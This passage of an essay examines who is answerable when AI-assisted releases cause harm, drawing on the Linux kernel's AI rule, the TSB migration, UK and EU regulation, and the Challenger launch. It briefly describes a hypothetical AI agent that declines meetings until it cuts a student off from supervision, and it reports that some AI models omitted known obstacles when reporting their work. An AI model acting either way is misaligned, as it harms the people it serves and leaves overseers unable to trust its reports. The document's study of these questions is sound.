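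The philosopher Kiener (2025) defends a milder way of taking responsibility. He treats it as a normative power, an ability to create a duty by declaring it, as people do when they make a promise. The person takes on answerability, the duty to explain a harm to those entitled to ask about it. She may also have to apologise, check on the people affected or prevent the harm from happening again.

This avoids the objection about fault, because a person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. It can also work after the event. A patient who ran out of medicine may want not only information but somebody who owes her an answer, so that she can insist on it or let the matter drop. A stranger could not give her this by claiming responsibility, since he would have nothing to explain. The person who wrote the reminder feature could tell her why nobody thought about customers with two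 prescriptions, but the approver could say little except that the checks had passed.

If taking responsibility is optional, perhaps nobody will take it. A company can deal with this by making answerability part of a job. Pressure from employers is also less worrying here, because an employer can reasonably require people to explain their work. But if everyone who gives an honest explanation loses their job, the approver will see little difference between answering and being punished.

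Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further and argue that some people are answerable without fault or any declaration. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence and declines so many meetings that it gradually cuts a student off from supervision. She approved none of these decisions, but she owes the student an answer because her role includes protecting the student from this kind of harm.

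The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can't be answerable if she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. Baum and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The group's head may have had no chance to notice the harm as it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions, by telling the agent which meetings to protect and regularly reading its records.

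This reply works much less well for the approver. She had no chance to notice the fault, and she could not have taken precautions earlier, because other people chose the tests, the screen and the number of releases. The manager who made those choices had the kind of opportunity Baum and colleagues describe. On their account, he should answer for the missing emails even if he designed the process carefully. He could still offer a justification or an excuse, and he would deserve blame only if both failed.

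All four approvers must still answer for their own signatures. Ruth has no good excuse, but Sam may have a complete one. Nadia would have to explain why she reviewed the release only as a formality, which Baum and colleagues do not count as real oversight. Owen can point to his warning. None of these answers reduces the manager's responsibility. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one person's share of responsibility shrinks when someone else is also responsible. The maker of an AI system and the person who set its instructions can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

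### Whether excusing the approver leaves a gap

People resist excusing the approver partly because they fear that nobody will then be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias stated the best-known version of this concern in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control what it will do, so holding them responsible when it does harm would be unfair. He called the result a responsibility gap.

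Others doubt that responsibility gaps exist. Daniel Tigard thinks our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Peter Königs asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when one arises and why it would be bad.

The missing emails are a poor example of a responsibility gap, because even if the approver is excused, whoever wrote the feature and the managers who divided up the work can still answer for them. Champagne and Tonkens limit the problem to robots that choose their own ends, and say that no military robot at the time raised it. The pharmacy's coding system was carrying out an engineer's request, so it falls outside that limit.

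A real responsibility gap is easier to imagine with a new AI model. Suppose the engineers run every sensible evaluation, the managers allow months for review, and the model still harms users in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Perhaps no one deserves blame, but that isn't obviously a moral disaster, since the company can still compensate the users, explain what happened and withdraw the model.

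The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) raises the possibility that people should sometimes overcome the wish to blame somebody after a harm. The essay also notes that blame can help people defend the values they share, so its absence might matter more in some areas than in others. Even where a responsibility gap is bad, blaming an approver who could not have known doesn't close it. Users would have someone to blame, but they would be wrong to think the right person had been held responsible.

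### The Linux kernel's rule on AI-assisted code

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that accompanies every contribution. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, make sure it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The developer Sasha Levin added the document after kernel maintainers reached a consensus at their 2025 summit.

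The sign-off certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement mainly about the contributor's right to submit the code. By itself, it gives little assurance of quality. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, describes the sign-off's purpose as ensuring that a human is accountable for every patch. The rule on AI also requires contributors to review the code, so a contributor who signs without reading it breaks the rule even if the code is harmless.

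The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* make the duty stricter. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and those who can't should not submit it. If they submit it anyway, the maintainers, who decide what enters each part of the kernel, may reject the work without detailed review.

Kernel developers have been less sure about how to record the AI's contribution. The Linux kernel rule originally required a tag that named the model. In July 2026 a developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the tag because many people ignored it, it advertised AI companies for free, and nobody had explained what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that the guidelines would still ask contributors to disclose their tools. A later version of the rule replaced the model's name with "LLM". None of these changes affected the contributor's responsibility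 for the code.

"Full responsibility" is ambiguous, though. It is more reasonable to read it as a duty to answer for the code, along with blame for any carelessness in reviewing it, than as blame for every bug. If it meant blame for every bug, a contributor who spent a month on careful testing would deserve blame for a fault that no expert could have found.

The rule can't guarantee that anyone does the review, just as a court's rules can't guarantee that lawyers look up their citations. According to the kernel's instructions for AI tools, maintainers waste too much time on unverified bug reports and untested fixes.

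### Why it matters who chooses the code

Despite these limits, the kernel's rule is much fairer to contributors than a similar rule would be to the pharmacy's approver, because contributors decide what to submit. A contributor who doesn't understand 600 lines of AI-written code can spend another week on them, ask the AI for a smaller change or throw the code away. He has no obligation to submit anything, so he can always follow the rule against signing what he can't defend.

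The approver can't both follow the same rule and do her job. Other people choose the 40 releases she receives each day, and her employer expects nearly all of them to go out.

The contributor's choice also makes him responsible on each of the accounts above. He controls what he sends and has time to learn what it does, so the excusing argument rarely applies to him. He knows in advance what he is accepting and can take precautions. He also gets the credit if the code is good.

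This assumes that the signer is free to refuse. Many people who write kernel code work for companies, and an engineer whose manager wants a driver accepted by Friday may feel much like Owen. The rule gives the engineer a reason to refuse, but it doesn't protect him from his employer.

Kernel maintainers are a closer match for the approver, since they also review more work than they can easily handle and don't choose what arrives. But they can reject a contribution, give it a low priority or ask its author to explain it until they are satisfied. A maintainer who runs out of time can let the code wait, while the approver is expected to sign anyway.

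If the approver could choose what to sign, she might sign six 600-line releases a day, at the reading pace allowed in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. She would then sign at most 1,500 releases a year. The other 8,500 would have to wait unless somebody else who understood them signed them.

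## What regulators and courts ask of the person who signed

Regulators and courts usually ask whether the signer did what a reasonable person in the same position would have done before signing, and rarely whether the decision to sign turned out to be right. A US judge applies this test of reasonableness to a lawyer whose filing cites invented cases, and a British regulator applied it to Carlos Abarca, who vouched for one of the largest software releases in the history of UK banking.

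### The TSB release

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept running its accounts on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, intending to move it onto a British version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's IT company, SABIS, would build the platform and then operate it. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and planned to move most of its systems in one weekend, after which going back would be practically impossible.

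Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), which sets out the case against him, states that he designed and managed the move, chaired the committee that oversaw building and testing, and was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

TSB first planned to move in November 2017. It wasn't ready, and Abarca played a major part in the decision to postpone. The new schedule also slipped, and TSB departed from some of the testing principles it had adopted to reduce risk. Meanwhile, services it had moved early, including the mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of these problems came from defects that testing had missed.

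On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. A few tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers and considered four of them critical. It had asked for written confirmations only the day before. Three of the critical suppliers had replied that they were confident, and the fourth replied on 10 April. All but one of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

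On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for TSB's board. In one paragraph he stated that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations. He ended the paragraph with "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." Staff had put SABIS's letter in an online evidence store, but nobody included it in the board's papers.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank, the board received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move. The memorandum was dated 14 April, and the board considered it on 18 April. A director who spent two minutes on each page would have needed more than 32 hours to read it.

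TSB moved its data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did branch technology. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

### What Abarca failed to question

The regulator found that Abarca had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, but didn't claim he knew the platform would fail. The letter was partly a statement of good intentions rather than a record of completed work. Abarca knew on 5 April that some tests were unfinished, but he didn't ask SABIS for an updated letter in the nearly two weeks before the board's decision. He also didn't check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its own suppliers told it.

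He had reason to ask, because the services that moved early had gone wrong, yet he didn't make sure TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to run the rest. TSB's chief risk officer had also warned the board in October 2017 that the bank couldn't see all the risks in SABIS's services, including those from its suppliers.

Abarca broke a rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory requirements, in this case those on outsourcing. A manager who takes reasonable steps meets this standard even if a failure follows. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. Because the test allows a range, two competent managers might choose different checks and both act reasonably.

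The steps must also be proportionate to the risk. An approver should ask more questions about an irreversible move affecting millions of customers than about a change to a button's colour, even if both need only one signature.

The regulator set the fine at 15% of Abarca's relevant annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. He settled early, which reduced the fine to £81,620 and meant that no tribunal tested the findings against him. The regulator did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. In December 2022, the regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, had together fined TSB £48.65 million, nearly 600 times Abarca's reduced fine.

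### Was Abarca a moral crumple zone?

Abarca's case seems to meet none of the conditions for a moral crumple zone, which are limited control, disproportionate blame and protection for people with more control. He had helped to postpone the move once, so he knew delay was possible. He could have demanded evidence from SABIS, whose business he understood better than almost anyone at TSB. The regulators also punished the bank first, and much more heavily.

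His best defence is that further questions might not have helped. SABIS's outstanding tests finished on 17 April, so if he had asked for an updated letter, SABIS might only have sent a more confident one. The direct causes of the failure were mostly problems with configuration, capacity and coding.

TSB planned to test its two data centres running together, as they would in normal use, but weeks before the move its IT department accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. The IT department didn't regard this as a risk, so it neither documented the decision nor raised it with senior committees. Errors in how the two centres worked together later interrupted customers' sessions on the app and website. The regulator criticised the bank for this decision but did not list it among Abarca's failings. If he had asked SABIS how the tests differed from normal use, he might have learned that only one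 centre was being tested, although that is far from certain.

Abarca could be to blame for not trying even if trying would have achieved nothing, like the man in Fischer and Ravizza's example who ignores a drowning child. The regulator went further and found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but it did not identify a particular fault that he would have found by asking.

Abarca shared responsibility for the decision with others. Another senior manager held part of the duty to meet the outsourcing rules, and the regulator considered the opinions of the bank's risk and audit teams inadequate for a project of this size. The regulator did not treat Abarca as the sole cause, and doing so might have been unfair.

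The board members' position was closer to that of the pharmacy's approver. They had at most four days to read an enormous file, and they relied on one paragraph for their view of SABIS. But a board can ask for the letter, question its author or postpone the decision, whereas the approver has 12 minutes and another release waiting.

### Naming a responsible person before anything fails

The regulator could connect the outsourcing failure to Abarca because TSB had given him that duty in writing two years earlier. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016, is meant to make such connections possible. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes its three parts. A regulator must approve people before they take the most senior roles. Firms must certify each year that staff in other potentially harmful roles are fit for them. Basic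 rules of conduct apply to almost everyone.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. Firms must also allocate certain "prescribed responsibilities", including compliance with the outsourcing rules, so that nobody can say after a failure that the duty was not theirs. If the firm breaks a rule, a statutory "duty of responsibility" allows the regulator to act against the manager in charge of that area, provided it can show the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but removed that requirement in 2016.

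The regime doesn't cover pharmacies. If it did, the pharmacy would have to record who was responsible for the release process, and do so before any patient missed her medicine. That person would probably be the manager who decides how many releases the approver gets. He would have a reason to ask whether 12 minutes was enough, because he might have to defend the number to a regulator. The approver would still have to do her own job with reasonable care.

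Such a map assigns only the duties its makers thought of, so a map of the pharmacy could still leave nobody responsible for asking which customers a feature would miss. The map would help only if somebody senior were responsible for the whole process, including finding the questions nobody had asked.

### Whether the regime works

There is little evidence about the regime's effects. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a lawyers' commentary from May 2026, reports that people generally think the regime has clarified responsibilities and improved governance. But by then nobody had faced a case under the duty of responsibility, and enforcement against individuals had not noticeably increased. Abarca was fined for breaking a conduct rule, which is a separate basis for action.

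The lack of cases could mean that managers now take more care or that the threat is weak, and the number of cases alone can't show which. The opinions aren't neutral, since many come from firms that bear the regime's costs.

Those firms have complained mostly about certification. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a consultation. A significant majority wanted the certification requirements removed from the statute, and several respondents described the certificate as a formality that added little to what they had already documented. A small minority thought certification supported a culture of accountability below the top level. The complaint about formality resembles the worry about an approver who signs 40 releases a day, since a firm can sign thousands of staff assessments without learning much about the people assessed.

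The government and regulators aim to halve the regime's administrative burden. Some small changes took effect in April 2026, and on 22 October the regulators proposed larger ones. They would abolish certification, which covers around 139,000 people according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Firms could also fill some senior roles by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The managers in those roles would still answer for the same duties, so the change would mainly affect who checks them before they start.

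The regulators also propose to remove the catch-all category of senior manager to which Abarca belonged, but lawyers' summaries differ on which firms this would affect. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) describes the category as common at banks and other firms with two regulators, and predicts that its holders' duties would pass to other senior managers. The National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) reports that the category would disappear only from firms regulated by the FCA alone, so the change would not affect a bank like TSB. If the category did disappear at banks, responsibility for technology might pass to a more powerful manager who is further from the work. That manager could have more money to fix a bad process but be less likely to notice the problem.

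The regulators accept that lighter rules may bring some extra risk. The FCA estimates that the changes will cut annual compliance costs of £434.5 million by about 53%, but there is no comparable estimate of how many failures the regime has prevented. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by 30 June, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

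### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on organisations. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. The relevant articles cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain regulated products.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The system must enable an overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. For some systems that identify people from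 biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a serious enough risk.

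These conditions are close to meaningful assessment. Both articles cover understanding and the power to intervene, but neither mentions time, which is an important omission. A regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of "necessary support", though a company might argue that training and a stop button were sufficient. The Act also requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and people who know about a bias may still have it.

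Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The provider or deployer pays them, and an employee doesn't become liable for them merely because her employer assigned her oversight. Her employer could still discipline her, or she could face a claim under national law.

The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). No one can yet say how regulators will interpret "necessary support", because they have not begun to enforce it.

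Even then, the two articles would probably not help the pharmacy's approver. Neither a reminder email nor an AI system that writes code is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The articles also concern people who oversee a system in operation, while she decides whether to release one.

The Act requires a different signed declaration before a provider sells or uses a high-risk system, stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must include the signer's name and job title and indicate on whose behalf they sign. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance, so the signer's name makes the declaration traceable without moving the company's duty onto the signer. The provider must also have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but the provider can decide how to divide them.

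### Who must answer inside an AI developer

The most capable AI models come under different rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale and is more specific than the Act about who should be accountable for them.

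Developers that sign this chapter commit to defining responsibilities at every level of the organisation. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee or independent body oversees risk management. Executives in charge of activities that create risk, such as research or product development, are responsible for managing it. Another executive, who doesn't run those activities, supports and monitors the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the process is sound. The developer must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

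This is probably the closest AI rules come to the British regime. It puts the head of research in a position like Abarca's, with authority to delay a release and resources to investigate it. But the code doesn't require regulators to approve these executives, and it doesn't fine them personally for failing to take reasonable steps.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how their internal governance ensures that they follow the framework. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer, not from the person who approved the release. The law lets the developer decide whose approval a release needs. It also protects employees who work on serious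 safety risks when they report certain dangers, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for reports, which must reach the company's directors at least quarterly. An approver who knows that her review is worthless might use this channel, but the protection covers catastrophic dangers, not ordinary bugs.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required a developer's safety plan to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

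On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Still, responsibility is better placed with a board committee than with the engineer who approves a release, because directors can change how the company makes its releases. Whether they do will depend on what they and the auditor choose to examine.

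All of these rules leave developers free to design their own release procedures. A company could have a board committee, an auditor and a published framework, and still discipline a junior engineer because her name was on the release record.

### Negligence and constant vigilance

Someone injured by a bad release can also sue for negligence. They must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their injury. This raises the question of what reasonable care means for someone whose job is to watch an automated system that is nearly always right.

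In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin argues that courts should not expect constant vigilance from people who oversee automated systems. People pay less attention during long periods of passive monitoring, so they are least ready to act when the system fails. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its pilots failed to notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. If the law requires constant vigilance, people will sometimes break it however hard they try.

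Htin builds the argument on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, P should be how much it lowers the probability of harm. Suppose an extra hour of review costs the pharmacy £50 and would catch an additional 10% of harmful releases. If 2% of releases are harmful, the hour lowers the chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points. If each harmful release costs patients £10,000 on average, the hour prevents an expected loss of £20, which is less than the £50 it costs, so skipping it would not be negligent.

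Suppose the pharmacy could spend £20,000 on a screen that listed the kinds of customer each test included, and that the screen would let the approver stop ten more harmful releases a year. It would prevent £100,000 of harm in its first year, so failing to provide it would be negligent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Htin wants to move the duty from the overseer to the organisations around her. The company can often buy a precaution for far less than the cost of the attention it would otherwise demand from her.

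Htin proposes requiring companies that use AI to design the overseer's job around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down reasons before seeing an algorithm's risk score, or staff might be trained on examples of the system failing. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their systems. If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and the companies using their systems would both have to monitor the systems after release and report serious failures.

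When an AI system detects a tumour that no doctor can see, a doctor may still be able to order another test at a finite cost. Htin therefore goes too far in suggesting that the burden of checking can approach infinity in such cases. Treating compliance with a standard as good evidence of care could also reward paperwork. TSB had a detailed assurance process and a 972-page memorandum, but the regulator still found that it had not adequately supervised its main supplier.

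### The case against easy excuses

The main objection is that people take less care when they know they will have an excuse. If the pharmacy's approver could say that nobody stays attentive for eight hours, she would have less reason to stay attentive at all. If she then caught 2% of harmful releases instead of 10%, the number that reached patients would rise from 180 to 196 a year.

Inattention is also partly a choice. Htin treats the distraction of Uber's safety driver as an example of how monitoring wears people down, but the driver had chosen to play a television show. A court that excused every lapse during a monitoring job would have to excuse this one too.

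Courts can separate these cases with a test they have long used for drivers who fall asleep. A sleeping driver can't brake, but he may have been negligent to keep driving when he felt drowsy. Similarly, a court could excuse the approver for missing a fault at half past four and still ask what she did when she realised she could no longer concentrate. She acted reasonably if she told her manager and stopped approving releases, but perhaps not if she said nothing and clicked through the last ten. She can meet this test without superhuman attention, but it is fair only if she can stop without losing her job.

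The same approach explains why the regulator's case against Abarca is stronger than most cases against people who monitor machines. He had nearly two weeks to ask for better evidence, so his failure was not a momentary lapse, and asking did not require unusual alertness.

Excusing the approver can also harm patients if courts do nothing else. A patient who proves that the approver was negligent can often recover money from the pharmacy that employs her, but not if the court decides that the approver did all that anyone could reasonably expect. The pharmacy could then benefit from overloading the approver, because the less time she had, the easier it would be to show that she wasn't negligent. To recover in negligence, the patient would have to prove that somebody else at the pharmacy was careless, or that the pharmacy itself was careless in giving one person 40 releases a day.

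## Arrangements that give an approver real control

A company that doesn't want to defend in court why one person was approving 40 releases a day can give its approver a manageable job. Some of the changes this requires are easy. Giving her enough time is harder, because she can review a few releases properly only if most of the others go out without her approval.

### Signing for what she checked

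The pharmacy could replace the "Approve" button with a statement that the approver completes herself, such as "I checked which kinds of customer the tests included. I did not read the code." If the statement is true when she signs it, it stays true whatever happens after the release.

Limited statements also expose gaps. If the approver didn't check who would miss an email, and nobody else's statement covers it, a manager can see this before the release goes out.

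The approver may narrow the statement she signs until it is worthless. "I confirmed that the tests passed" is safe to sign but adds nothing. The company therefore has to decide which checks deserve a person's time.

### Eight releases instead of 40

Suppose the pharmacy picks the eight riskiest releases each day and the approver spends an hour on each. The other 32 go out without a signature, and the pharmacy answers for them as an organisation. If the eight contain half of the harmful releases and she catches 60% of those, then over the year she stops 60 harmful releases and signs 40 others, while another 100 go out unsigned.

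With 12 minutes for each release, she stopped 20 faulty releases and signed 180. The number that reach patients now falls from 180 to 140. She misses about ten that she would have caught among the low-risk releases, but catches 50 more among the others. She also finds a fault in one review in 33 instead of one in 500, so she has more reason to keep looking.

These figures are as invented as the earlier ones, and the result depends heavily on two of them. The number she stops is 200, multiplied by the share of harmful releases that the sorting puts in front of her and by the share of those that she catches:

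| Harmful releases among the eight | Share she catches | Stopped | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 80% | 60% | 96 | 64 | 40 |
| 20% | 60% | 24 | 16 | 160 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The third row shows what she would achieve if the pharmacy chose the eight at random, which is still slightly better than the present arrangement. The last row is worse. It shows the result if she learns no more from an hour with the same screen than she did from 12 minutes, in which case the pharmacy has only reduced the number of releases she looks at.

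There is some evidence that companies can sort releases this well. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained at Meta to predict which code changes would cause a severe fault. A simple statistical model that held back the riskiest 10% of changes caught about 28% of the severe faults, and the best language model caught about half as many again. It is therefore optimistic but not absurd to assume that a fifth of releases could contain half of the harmful ones. But these models learn from faults that somebody noticed, so they could easily give a low risk score to a feature that fails to send an email without showing an error.

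The pharmacy could also sort releases by their possible effect on patients, regardless of how likely they are to fail. If the approver had to review every release that affects whether patients get their medicine or hear about it, the reminder emails would have been among her eight. Authors who dislike waiting will learn to describe their changes so that the rule doesn't apply. To catch this, she could spend one of her eight hours on a release picked at random from the other 32. She would then stop about six fewer releases a year, and because a year's sample would include only about three harmful releases, it would give a rough warning at best.

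About 2.1% of the signed releases do harm, compared with 1.25% of the unsigned ones, because the pharmacy sends the dangerous ones to the approver. A manager could easily conclude that the approver's review makes releases less safe, even though she removed most of the harmful releases she saw.

### Evidence the approver can question

Even an hour is not enough time for the approver to read all 600 lines of the reminder feature. She needs to know where to look, and the AI system's summary is a poor guide.

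OpenAI found that two models it released in November 2026 were more likely than an earlier model to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An approver who relies on a coding system's own report may not learn about the problem it ran into, which is probably what she most needs to know.

She therefore needs evidence that wasn't selected by the coding system. For the reminder emails, a list of the test customers would have been enough to raise the doubt. If she could also run the feature on a customer she made up, she could confirm the problem. The record of failed attempts would help too, as would requiring the author to answer her questions before the release.

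Engineers would need time to build all this, and adding everything at once would make the useful parts hard to find. The pharmacy could start with the evidence that would have revealed its last few harmful releases.

### An owner for each earlier stage

Approvers will get better evidence only if someone has the job of producing it. At the pharmacy, nobody was assigned to think about unusual customers. The pharmacy could give each stage an owner who states what was and wasn't checked, and make one manager responsible for anything no stage covers.

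An owner has to be able to change the stage she owns. If the test owner can't delay a release to write another test, she is accountable for a stage she can't control, as the approver was, and the pharmacy has created a second moral crumple zone.

### Allan McDonald and the Challenger launch

Even an approver with time and good evidence needs the power to stop the release by refusing it. Allan McDonald lacked that power in January 1986. He worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets in sections sealed with rubber O-rings. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA that the rings might not seal in the cold. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was below freezing.

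NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer among themselves, then reversed the recommendation.

NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. McDonald was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site and would normally have signed it, but he declined. His superior, Joe Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it to Florida. Challenger launched the next day and broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died.

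McDonald understood the danger and was willing to refuse, so he met most of the conditions for effective oversight. But NASA's procedure required a signature from Thiokol, not from McDonald himself, so someone more senior could sign instead.

McDonald and another Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later said that the burden of proof had been reversed that night. Thiokol usually had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but this time the engineers had to show that the rockets would fail. The pharmacy's approver would be in the same position if she could refuse only after proving a fault, because she usually has doubts but no proof.

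### The Qualified Person in medicine manufacture

The medicines in a pharmacy have usually passed a stricter approval than its software. Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, a medicine manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person who meets legal minimums for education and experience. A Qualified Person must certify each batch before the manufacturer can put it on the market. A sales director can't sign instead, and if the Qualified Person does nothing, the batch isn't released.

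The approver certifies only that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law and the terms of the product's licence. EU guidance lets her rely on other people's records, even from other factories, if she has good reason to trust how they work. The company that holds the licence remains responsible for the medicine's safety.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the manufacturer pays the Qualified Person's salary. Another is that a company with two Qualified Persons could take a doubtful batch to the second if the first refused to certify it. The second would still have to make the same certification under the same legal duty. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects this duty, whereas Kilminster had no comparable obligation when he signed.

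American rules give the manufacturer's quality control unit the authority to approve or reject a batch, so a binding refusal doesn't have to come from a named individual. It is hard to say which system produces safer medicines, because the two differ in many other ways.

Software is also harder to certify than a batch of tablets. A Qualified Person compares each batch with a specification that regulators have already accepted. The reminder feature failed because its description was incomplete, so checking the feature against that description would not have revealed the missing customers.

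### What makes a refusal count

The approver at the pharmacy would have a real power to refuse if the release did not go ahead without her consent, if a stated doubt were reason enough, and if refusing took no more work than approving. Refusing would also have to be safe for her, or she would soon stop doing it.

Somebody has to be able to overrule the approver, because an absolute veto would sometimes do harm, for instance if she blocked an urgent repair she had misunderstood. Recording that person's name isn't much protection, since Kilminster put his name on the fax. The decision should go to somebody who isn't responsible for the deadline and who has to answer her objection in writing before the release goes ahead.

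### Dissent that reaches the people deciding

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had originally recommended against launching, or that its engineers were still opposed. Lower-level managers knew of the objection but did not pass it up to them.

Recording dissent addresses this failure only if the record goes with the release. When an approver tells her manager that she can't assess something, the manager's superiors may still see only a green tick. If her objection appears beside the tick, whoever makes the decision has to do so knowing about it. The record also protects her afterwards, because nobody can plausibly claim that she was satisfied.

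An approver who objected to everything would protect herself just as well, but her objections would not be informative. The pharmacy could ask her to add a sentence saying what would settle her doubt, such as one test with a particular kind of customer. The author could then act on the objection instead of arguing with it.

Protection from retaliation is harder to arrange. After McDonald told the commission about the dispute, Thiokol took away much of his job. The company reinstated him only after members of Congress objected, which is help that few approvers can expect. He then led the redesign of the booster joints.

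### Who decides on releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers of the most capable AI models make far fewer major releases than the pharmacy does and can spend months on each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight as a common feature of developers' policies, although the companies arrange it differently.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends the safeguards a release needs. The *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lets the company's leadership approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Because the group's objections aren't binding, its members are closer to McDonald's position than to a Qualified Person's. The framework also didn't name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

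OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a rule that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This record is more useful than a signature because someone can later check whether those conditions have arisen. The document makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU's code of practice, but it doesn't name an individual who approves a release.

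The procedure may be changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see all of them.

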